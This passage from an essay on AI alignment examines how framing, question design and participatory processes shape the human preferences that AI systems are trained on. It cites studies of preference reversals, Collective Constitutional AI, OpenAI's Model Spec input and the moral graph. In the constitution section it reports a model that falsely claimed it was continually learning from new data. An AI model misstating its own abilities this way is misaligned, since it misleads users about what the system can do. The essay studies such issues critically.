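With the one-direction assumption, between 40% and 70% of all respondents prefer privacy, depending on what the frame-dependent people prefer. Without it, the share could be anything from 10% to 100%, but at least 57% of the consistent choosers would still favour privacy. The hospital can test the assumption by looking for groups, such as older patients, in which the second wording raises support for privacy. Finding one would disprove the assumption, but it could still be false if the hospital finds none.

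The preferences of consistent choosers can be generalized to everyone only if consistency and preference are unrelated, which Goldin and Reck think will often be false. People who care strongly about privacy may be hard to sway, while those who would accept either policy follow the wording. Education might also affect both how people feel about their data and how easily a default influences them. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks frame-dependent people have no preference worth counting doesn't need to generalize and can stop at the 57% figure.

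Their data illustrate the difficulty. At a large health care and insurance firm, 49% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86% when the firm enrolled them automatically. Under the four assumptions, 63% of employees would have made the same choice either way, and 78% of those preferred to join. But groups with more consistent choosers also had larger majorities for joining, so the consistent employees were probably not typical. When the researchers adjusted for pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 71% of the employees whose choice depended on the default preferred to join. When they instead assumed that people follow the default because little is at stake for them, the estimate fell to 56%. Both approaches found that most employees overall preferred to join, but the estimated share was 75% under the first and 69% under the second.

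A better survey can narrow the range. Goldin and Reck propose varying something that makes people easier or harder to sway without changing what they want, such as time pressure. Suppose the hospital's 70% and 40% came from people who had to answer quickly, and that with more time the figures are 60% and 45%. With more time, 45% of people choose privacy under both wordings, 40% reject it under both, and 15% depend on the wording, so the range for the whole population narrows to between 45% and 60%. The extra time also made another 15% of people consistent. One third of them chose privacy, compared with 57% of those who were consistent under pressure. The method works only if extra time helps people express a preference they already have. If people form their preferences while they answer, more time might produce a different preference.

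*Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues, against Salant and Rubinstein and against Bernheim and Rangel, that frames matter for people's welfare. If so, an analyst who removes the frame may also remove something that matters for their welfare.

### Sorting answers into four kinds

While economists' methods estimate what groups prefer, Ghafouri and colleagues want AI developers to check individual answers before training on them. They divide answers into four kinds and propose tests to tell the kinds apart.

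| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Proposed test | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask again in different words with the same meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
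| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | Reverse the order of the options; look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be fully settled | Check for agreement across all these tests and with answers on related questions | Train on it, keeping real disagreements visible |

For choices between two options, the score on each test is the share of questions on which a person's two answers match. Someone who guesses will give matching answers about half the time, so a score near 0.5 when the same question is asked twice suggests a non-attitude. For ratings on a 100-point scale, the researchers suggest counting two answers as a match if they are within, say, 15 points of each other. A developer could then combine an annotator's scores into one measure of reliability and give less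 weight to unreliable annotators when training the reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, as one option, first repeating the same question and then testing different framings of it. A developer who ran only the framing test might mistake ordinary inconsistency for constructed preferences.

A defender of current practice could reply that the four categories are unnecessary because statisticians already have models that give each annotator and each question its own error rate. The researchers accept that such models are available but argue that the kinds of answer need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some if one records the frame. Treating both as noise of different sizes would lose that distinction.

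The boundary between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is less objective than the tests make it seem. The researchers classified inconsistent ratings by asking whether the content gave anyone a plausible reason to hold a preference. They decided that a greeting did not, so they counted conflicting ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes. A chatbot's neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive, so they counted one person's ratings of 87 and 54 as a constructed preference. They acknowledge that this was a matter of interpretation. Someone might have a real opinion about a greeting for a reason the researchers did not think of, such as a dislike of cheerful chatbots.

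### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A person's answers can be consistent without telling the hospital what it wants to know. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who judge whether replies are "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each may apply her own meaning consistently and pass every test in the table, but their scores measure different things. The researchers concede that no consistency test will detect this difference.

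Goldin and Reck's method also misses errors that are present under every frame. Suppose both of the hospital's wordings mention "records from other clinics", and most patients assume this means blood tests. They will agree to share these records under either wording, and the method will count them as preferring to share. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this problem. In their example, people who are impatient whenever they choose may consistently take a smaller sum of money now, even if by their own long-term standards they would prefer to wait for a larger one.

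Supporters of measurement can answer that consistency was always meant to be only one requirement. Psychometricians also check whether different groups understand a question the same way. Suppose nurses and patients answer most privacy questions alike, but 80% of nurses and only 50% of patients agree that the assistant should use "relevant" records. The two groups may be reading "relevant" differently, and interviewers could confirm this by asking people to explain the question in their own words. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a genuine preference should fit the person's related attitudes and predict her behaviour.

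This is a good reply where the hospital can find out what people meant or observe what they do. For example, it could check whether patients who rated privacy highly later decline to share their records. But patients would make that decision on a form with its own wording and default. If the default changes what they choose, their behaviour is also subject to framing, and the hospital still needs another reason to trust one form over another.

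## The view that values are formed while people answer

A patient who rates privacy highly in a survey and then accepts a form's default of sharing her records may not have had a settled view on privacy before either occasion. Decision researchers including Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and John Payne argue that people often have no answer ready for an unfamiliar and complex question, and build one from whatever the task brings to mind. A different task brings other things to mind, so the same person can reach a different answer. Few patients have considered how triage software should treat another clinic's records, so they are likely to construct their preferences in this way when the hospital asks.

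### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which people considered pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

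In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should also ask more for it, but 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The table shows the answers for six pairs.

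| | Asked more for the safer bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Indifference between the bets does not explain these contradictions. The students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if they did not.

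Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random mistakes could be responsible. Suppose a share *p* of the answers came from a true preference for the safer bet, and students made mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If *a* and *b* are the shares in the top row of the table and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

From the students' answers, the right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits. The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but priced it higher than the other bet only 11.6% of the time.

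Reversals were less common in a second experiment, where people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. They persisted in a third, where 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. These students made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five sometimes did. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, casino patrons in Las Vegas showed the same pattern.

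The two researchers attribute the reversals to how people use the information in each task. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A student who starts at $16 and halves it asks $8 for the long shot, about twice its average payoff, while the $4 prize of the safer bet needs hardly any adjustment. When people choose between the bets, they don't have this starting point because they can compare them feature by feature.

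The second experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this explanation. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when it carried the smaller loss. The difference in losses had no such effect on their prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but had almost no relation to choices.

A preference reversal can expose a person to repeated losses. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for that bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students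 who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this scheme, and two insisted that their original answers were right.

Someone who believes in stable values can accept all of this by treating each response format as a frame with its own effect. On this view, the students had a preference between the bets, and pricing distorted it more than choosing did. The experiments cannot rule this out, but they give no reason to treat choosing as the accurate task, since prices reflected some features of the bets that choices did not. The students who changed their answers may have been correcting a mistake, or they may have formed a new preference with the experimenter's encouragement.

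The hospital could run into the same problem. If patients choose between an assistant that reads outside records and one that does not, they can compare privacy with accuracy directly. If they are asked instead how many extra minutes they would wait to keep their records private, they may start from the length of a normal wait. Patients could then choose the private assistant but give a short waiting time, which would make them appear to put a low value on privacy.

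### From articulated values to basic values

People who construct a preference work it out from values they already hold, which is different from guessing. In 1991, Fischhoff described a range of assumptions that researchers can make about the people they question. At one end, researchers assume that people have articulated values, meaning they already know what they want on whatever they are asked about. At the other end, researchers assume that people have only basic values, a few broad commitments from which they must work out everything else. In between, people have firm views on some parts of a question and need help with the rest.

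People are more likely to have articulated values on a question if they know the topic well, have lived with the consequences and have discussed it with others. A nurse probably knows whether she would rather work nights or weekends. When the hospital asks her how to weigh access to psychiatric notes against the risk of missing a stroke, she may have only a general loyalty to her patients and a dislike of prying. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, point out that people look for cues when they work from basic values to a specific preference, and these cues can be helpful or manipulative.

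A researcher can misjudge whether someone already has a settled view. If the hospital wrongly assumes that the nurse has one on psychiatric notes, it will record her first reaction as if she had thought it through. It may also wrongly assume that she has no view on night shifts, guide her through the arguments, and talk her out of something she already knew.

In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein described three ways questions can distort the answers of people who are unsure what they want. A confusing question adds random error. A question that hints at the right answer pushes everyone the same way. A question that implies people should have clear and coherent opinions leads them to give more extreme answers than they have grounds for. A 100-point scale for rating concern about privacy could have this last effect, because it suggests that a patient's concern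 has an exact size.

They concluded that the person asking the questions may have to help people create and express their values through conversation. They also warned that even great care might not remove deep inconsistencies. The nurse might discuss the records for an hour and still want two things that the hospital cannot give her together.

### A building code for preferences

If the elicitor helps to form the answer, researchers need a way to tell good help from bad. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares the task to architecture rather than archaeology. On this view, there is no existing preference for the elicitor to misidentify, but a preference can still be badly constructed. The paper therefore calls for a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in the way people construct their preferences.

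Under such a code, the hospital would examine how a patient reached her answer. She might have overlooked an option, avoided a difficult trade-off, or relied on whichever feature was easiest to express on the scale. Any of these would be a fault even if she gave the same answer every time.

The right procedure also depends on whether the answers will be used for prediction or design, a distinction Payne and colleagues make. If the hospital wants to predict how many patients will tick a box on the consent form, it should test the form on people who are as hurried and worried as its real patients will be. If it wants to design a fair policy on outside records, it should give people time, information and more than one way of looking at the issue. Similarly, an AI developer may be able to use quick reactions to chatbot replies to predict which replies users will like, but those reactions are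 a poor basis for a rule about when the chatbot should refuse.

Putting the code into practice takes a lot of work for each respondent, and *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an early attempt with just two managers of oyster habitats. A badly constructed preference may also go undetected, because there is no true value to compare it with. The best available sign of quality may be that the respondent stands by her answer after seeing the question asked in other ways. Ghafouri and colleagues look for the same sign when they test for genuine preferences, so in practice the two views lead to some of the same checks.

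### Paying for birds and lakes

The longest dispute over constructed preferences concerned contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people how much they would pay for a public good such as a clean lake. These goods have no market price, so economists used the answers to estimate their value. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1993) lists wetlands, water quality and forest wildlife among the subjects of such surveys. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, the method also mattered to courts and companies, because the answers could help determine how much a polluter owed.

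Critics found that people's answers hardly changed with the amount of the good on offer. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported that Vancouver residents offered to pay, on average, about as much for better rescue equipment and trained staff as others did for a far wider set of environmental services that included them. In another survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these were prices for birds, each bird would be worth 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

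While writing rules on oil-spill damage, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was reliable enough to use. In its 1993 report, the panel recommended interviewing people in person and having them vote for or against a programme at a stated cost. It said interviewers should describe the programme accurately, remind people of their budgets and of similar goods, let them decline to answer, and ask for their reasons. Researchers should also check that people offered to pay more for larger benefits. The panel concluded that surveys meeting its standards could give courts a starting point for assessing damages.

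Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the strange results on poor technique or explained them with ordinary economics. For example, someone who has already paid to clean up one lake has less money left and may care less about the next one. Defenders could also cite careful surveys in which people offered more money for larger benefits. But that is a weak test, because an offer that rises only from $80 to $88 when the number of birds increases a hundredfold would still pass.

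In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) replied that better technique could not solve the problem, because people were using dollars to express how strongly they felt. They suggested that people who hear about a large group often react to a typical member of it. Someone who pictures one bird covered in oil will feel much the same whether the survey mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000.

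Their evidence included a study of 37 public issues, such as a threat to the peregrine falcon. Each of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 9 to 19 of them. Some said how much they would pay for a proposed remedy, and others rated their support for it, the satisfaction they would get from contributing, or the importance of the problem. The issues ranked in much the same order on all four measures, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. The reliability of each measure was only slightly higher, at 0.85 to 0.90.

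Hypothetical jury awards followed a similar pattern. In one study, 899 adults read about cases in which a company's product had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely it deserved punishment, and the rest set damages. The three measures ranked the 28 cases similarly. In a further experiment, people made large companies pay much more than small ones, although company size did not affect how outraged they were or how severely they wanted to punish the company.

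Kahneman and colleagues summarise these results in an equation:

answer = shared feeling + effect of the kind of response + random error.

This equation looks almost the same as the one for stable values, but the first term means something different. The shared feeling is a reaction to the thing as described, and people may feel differently about the same meat when it is labelled "5% fat" than when it is labelled "95% fat-free". Changing the description can therefore change the quantity the hospital wants to measure, and averaging more answers to one description will not show what people would have felt about another.

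These results also limit the idea that preferences are constructed, because four different measures would not rank 37 issues so similarly if people built every answer from scratch. The rankings agree for group averages, though the researchers caution that they may not agree for each individual. Still, a survey might reliably show that patients mind sharing psychiatric notes more than sharing blood tests, without showing how many missed emergencies they would accept to prevent either. The hospital needs this second kind of information if it wants numerical weights for privacy and accuracy.

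Gregory and colleagues accepted the criticism but still wanted to ask the public. They argued that ordinary surveys are too hard because people must put a single sum of money on a complicated good. They proposed using methods from decision analysis to help people break the good into parts and structure their values. Some of the NOAA panel's rules, such as the reminders about budgets and similar goods, also prompt people to consider things they might have missed. An economist who believed in stable values could defend these reminders as a way to measure those values more accurately, while Payne and colleagues could defend them as a way to help people construct their values better.

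### When a different answer is reasonable

People who change their answer when the wording changes are not always making a mistake. Grüne-Yanoff describes an experiment in which the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie put a full glass of water and an empty one on a table. They asked participants to pour half the water into the other glass and then place the "half-empty" glass at the table's edge. Most people moved the glass that had been full. Both glasses held the same amount, but people took "half-empty" to mean the one that had lost water. So a speaker's choice between two accurate descriptions can give the listener information. A nurse who reads that the assistant "misses 5 of 100 emergencies" might reasonably suspect that the writer had expected fewer.

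This may also account for part of the result in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The statement that 200 people will be saved leaves out the other 400, and readers may take the partial description as a recommendation. Grüne-Yanoff reports that the framing effect disappeared in experiments that described the certain programme's outcome in full. Tversky and Kahneman instead likened framing effects to optical illusions, and noted that the effects persisted even when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes.

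Sher and McKenzie's argument works only when the wording is evidence of something. If the hospital assigns the two versions at random, the nurse's suspicion is understandable but wrong, because nobody chose "misses 5" to tell her anything. The hospital can prevent the misunderstanding by writing "catches 95 and misses 5". The argument also doesn't explain the bets very well, since a request for a price gives no evidence about which bet is better.

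In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the bolder claim that a rational person can respond differently to two descriptions of an act while knowing that they describe the same act. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis means killing her. Bermúdez thinks that each description draws attention to valid reasons that the other leaves in the background.

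A patient who sees sharing her records as both protection against a missed stroke and an intrusion is in a similar position. Bermúdez's defence does not extend to equivalent descriptions such as "catches 95" and "misses 5". It also assumes that the person has both descriptions in mind, whereas a survey usually shows her only one. The defence can explain why Agamemnon or a thoughtful patient feels torn, but he still has to decide whether to sail, and the hospital would still not know which of her reactions to build into the software.

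### The elicitor as co-author

If people form their values partly in response to the task, whoever designs the task helps shape the values given to an AI system. The hospital cannot avoid this by looking for a neutral question. If it mentions psychiatric notes, it brings one concern to mind, and if it leaves them out, some patients will agree to share records without thinking of them. The hospital therefore has to explain why it chose these considerations, this format and this role for the people answering.

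AI researchers sometimes shape answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained people, or changed the question, so that their choices would better fit the mathematical model used by the learning algorithm. Changing the question alone could shift people's choices and improve what the algorithm learned, though the effect varied between settings. Someone who believes in stable values can see the training as teaching people to use a measuring instrument properly. But if people form their preferences as they answer, the training also affects what they prefer, so a closer fit to the model is not enough to show that the system has learned something they care about.

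Such influence can outlast the task. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) discusses research on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that experimenters have secretly swapped their choice for the option they rejected. In earlier studies, people who were misled this way about which face they had chosen later favoured the face they had first rejected. When experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, the change shifted how those people intended to vote.

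Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can still learn from constructed preferences. If an annotator picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts, they consider this a weak preference that a developer could defensibly train on. But the 75% depends on which contexts the developer includes. With different instructions and examples, the same annotator might pick A only half the time, so the developer must justify the choice of contexts as well as each question.

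Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the argument to systems already in use. They regard elicitation as an intervention in how people form preferences, and point out that AI systems continue to affect this process as people use them. A chatbot trained on this year's answers may influence what its users want next year, when the developer asks them again. They do not conclude that all influence is wrong, since schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately. They want developers to make sure that people's values stay coherent, and that people endorse those values on reflection and are not manipulated.

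Someone has to apply these standards, and the elicitor usually has a stake in the answers. The hospital's assistant will be more accurate if patients share their records, so the hospital has a reason to mention missed strokes and leave out psychiatric notes. Even if the hospital sincerely believed this wording was the fairest, its patients could reasonably object that they had no say in it.

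## The view that participation gives the answers their authority

On this view, people affected by an AI system have a right to a say in how it behaves, and their answers count because of that right. Better measurement would therefore not resolve an objection about who decides. Patients might agree that their hospital had recorded their opinions accurately and still believe that they should help make the rules for software that affects how long they wait.

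The philosopher Iason Gabriel made an influential version of the argument in 2020. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. The process for choosing these principles should give nobody an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike a rule may then accept it because they accept how the group reached it.

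Supporters also have practical reasons. Huang and colleagues note that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that works on public input, considers such input crucial because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. The case from rights can hold even when the practical case does not. If the hospital had a program that predicted its patients' votes perfectly, it would no longer need to ask them to learn what they wanted, but they could still claim a right to vote.

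On this view, a wording that shifts the answers does not necessarily undermine their authority, whereas someone trying to measure a settled value would treat the shift as error. Voters in an election may decide in the polling booth, and their votes still bind the loser. But the hospital's vote would lose much of its force if a manager had chosen the wording because it favoured the answer she wanted.

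### What an annotator's judgement stands for

Annotators also help to decide how AI systems behave, but their role is often unclear. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles, called extension, evidence and authority. Suppose an annotator marks a joke as offensive and the developer thinks it is harmless. If her job is to extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider, the developer can overrule her. If her judgement is evidence, either about the joke or about what the community thinks of it, the developer should take it into account but may still disagree. If she has authority, as a member of a group that represents the public, the developer has a reason to act on the group's decision even if it thinks the decision is wrong.

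Each role calls for different recruits and different questions.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which reply best fits company policy? |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this reply true? |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? |
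| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? |

An instruction that changes the annotator's role therefore changes the question, and a vague instruction leaves her to guess which role she has. In Coyne's example, InstructGPT's developers asked annotators to make sure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might apply what she takes to be company policy while another applies her own standards. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree. He classes the project mainly as extension because the InstructGPT researchers said elsewhere that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and because they screened prospective annotators partly by how often their answers matched the researchers' own.

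The roles also call for different checks. Agreement is a sensible test for annotators who are all trying to get the same fact right, but representatives of a divided public ought to disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to people whose answers change from one day to the next. That makes sense for measurement, but if those people are exercising a right to decide, it looks more like taking votes away from the undecided.

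Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority. He thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to the group's authority, which the developer may do by how it sets up the task. To the objection that a group cannot have independent authority over the company that recruits and instructs it, Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and even give some of them the power to supervise the government. The comparison works only if the developer then does not interfere with the group, since an agency is not independent if a minister can rewrite its rulings.

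He also warns of what he calls responsibility laundering. A developer might advertise its annotators as experts or representatives while continuing to overrule them, so that other people seem to share the blame for a harmful system. His main recommendation is to split annotation into separate tasks and decide the annotators' role in each. The hospital could treat nurses' answers about which symptoms are urgent as evidence, and give a representative group of patients authority over the use of outside records.

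### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and CIP ran Collective Constitutional AI, the project in which Huang and colleagues collected rules for a chatbot from the public. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per person.

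The votes revealed two opinion groups, and the statements that scored well in both became 75 principles. About half of the ideas in these principles also appeared in the constitution Anthropic's employees had written for its chatbot, Claude. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It also behaved differently in some conversations. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to give a view.

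The organisers made several framing decisions, starting with the 21 seed statements they used as examples. Seven of these drew on Anthropic's constitution. Because Huang and colleagues published the seeds, the votes and the final principles, outsiders can trace what happened to each seed. At least nine of the 21 appear in the public constitution, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine drew on Anthropic's constitution. In Anthropic's account of the project, Huang and colleagues cite a principle about the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment as an example of agreement between the public and the company, but the organisers had supplied that statement themselves. Participants voted for it, so the agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence of common ground than if participants had proposed the statement.

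The seeds do not seem to have had an unusual advantage in the voting, since somewhat under half of all statements scored high enough to qualify. Their effect on what people wrote is harder to judge. The first participants had to vote on the seeds before they could propose anything, and later participants voted on the first participants' proposals.

The "pass" button also mattered. A statement's score depends on the proportion of each group that agrees, so a pass lowers it as much as a disagreement does. If 80% of each group support a rule and everyone else passes, the rule scores 0.64, below the effective cut-off of about 0.72, although nobody opposes it. A different scoring rule could have penalised uncertainty less than opposition.

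CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria that the two organisations had agreed in advance. Many of the statements it removed were duplicates or nonsense, but it also removed some that it considered irrelevant or impossible to carry out through a constitution, including one that would have restricted the use of AI by people with a criminal record. Someone whose main concern was who should have access to the chatbot could not express it in this process.

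The staff then had to rewrite general statements as instructions for choosing between two replies. For example, a rule that the AI should be respectful became an instruction to choose the most respectful reply. This works for respect but less well for some other qualities. One principle was to choose the reply that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the resulting model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to keep learning and that its creators were constantly training it on new data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly replied that its knowledge was set during training. People who wanted an AI that learned from its mistakes may therefore have got a model that claimed this ability without having it.

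Participants had not seen examples of how a model would apply their statements, which Huang and colleagues list as something to improve. They also leave testing how much their own choices affected the result to future work. The process partly met Coyne's conditions for authority, since the sample was roughly representative and participants' votes largely determined the principles. But that authority applied only to an experimental model, because Claude still used the constitution written by Anthropic's employees at the time.

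### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge a chatbot's replies instead of proposing rules for it. Roughly a third of them were in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaviour takes shape.

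Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, scored a set of criteria and wrote criteria of their own. A language model had written three of the replies to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o had written the fourth as it normally would. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. Instead, OpenAI had another model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

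The 80% figure depends partly on the replies that OpenAI offered. Four replies make six pairs. If one reply is so poor that participants and the model all rank it last, they will agree on the three pairs that include it. Even if they agreed on the other three only by chance, they would agree on 75% of pairs overall. OpenAI does not claim that its replies were like this, but four good replies would be a harder test. The company also acknowledges that the model had learned from human preferences during earlier training. The model may therefore have agreed with participants for reasons that had little to do with the Spec.

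A list of replies can also leave out what people would have preferred. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that the preferences of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, varied substantially more than the replies of current language models. OpenAI tried to address this by generating replies from different points of view, but those points of view still came from a model.

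OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, suggested new wording for the Spec and checked whether the change brought its rankings closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals in light of safety policy and practical limits, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

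In Coyne's terms, OpenAI mostly treated the answers as evidence, since the company kept the final decision. It had a reason to keep it, because participants judged one conversation at a time, and a permissive rule that seems harmless in a single conversation might allow political manipulation on a large scale. But the same limitation makes it harder to say that the public authorised the resulting Spec, since people could have done so only if someone had asked them to weigh the wider risks.

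In January 2026, OpenAI published more of what the participants had said. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of the criteria that people used to judge replies. For each prompt, participants rated six supplied criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They released a full version that keeps conflicting views and a core version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted no moral or religious commentary and others wanted the Islamic context explained. Both requests appear only in the full version. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

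The supplied criteria had a built-in advantage. Many people rated each of them, but only the person who wrote a new criterion saw and rated it. The full version's scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as one with a single rating and the same average. Giving more weight to wider support is reasonable, but nobody else had the chance to support a new criterion.

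Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria predicted people's preferences. They wrote new replies to 140 of the prompts and had 982 people rank them, including 297 who had not taken part before. When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The higher-scoring reply also had the better average ranking across the group in about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. These results suggest that the criteria captured something people cared about, particularly as a group. They do not show whether supplying a different set of six criteria would have changed the scores.

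### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe a process designed to avoid a simple vote. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. To get past slogans, it asked what people paid attention to when they made such choices, then summarised each person's value on a card.

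Participants then read short stories, written by a language model, about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each judgement that one value was wiser than another for a given situation became an arrow between two cards. The cards and arrows formed the "moral graph", and values with many arrows pointing to them became candidates for guiding a model. The researchers left training such a model to later work.

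About 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and a similar proportion thought the graph was fair even if it did not favour their own value. If authority comes from a fair process, this kind of evidence matters most, because it suggests that people might accept a result they had not wanted. In the abortion case, values from women who had themselves sought advice about an abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts.

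The process still relies heavily on framing. The interviewer's questions affect what people say, and its summary may make a vague thought sound clearer than it was. A story about a person who changes her mind can also make readers see the change as progress, and some of them might approve of the opposite change if the story were reversed. Participants could find the process fair without knowing how much this framing had affected the graph.

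### What the organisers published and tested

Organisers can publish a framing decision without testing whether it changed the result.

| Decision | What they published | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Seed statements in Collective Constitutional AI | All 21 | No test of their influence |
| Moderation of statements | The criteria, and the data before and after processing | No test of other criteria |
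| Rewriting statements as principles | The final principles and a list of merged statements | How the trained model behaved, but not other ways to rewrite them |
| OpenAI's prompts and replies | The dataset | No reported test of a different selection |
| OpenAI's proposed changes to its Spec | A description of the methods | Fit with rankings and explanations, but not participants' approval |
| Supplied criteria in CoVal | The dataset | Whether criteria predicted rankings of new replies |

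Most of the tests come after the framing decisions. They can show that a finished constitution changes a model's behaviour, or that a set of criteria predicts rankings, but not that different seeds or prompts would have produced the same constitution or criteria.

### Small groups and a lung-disease app

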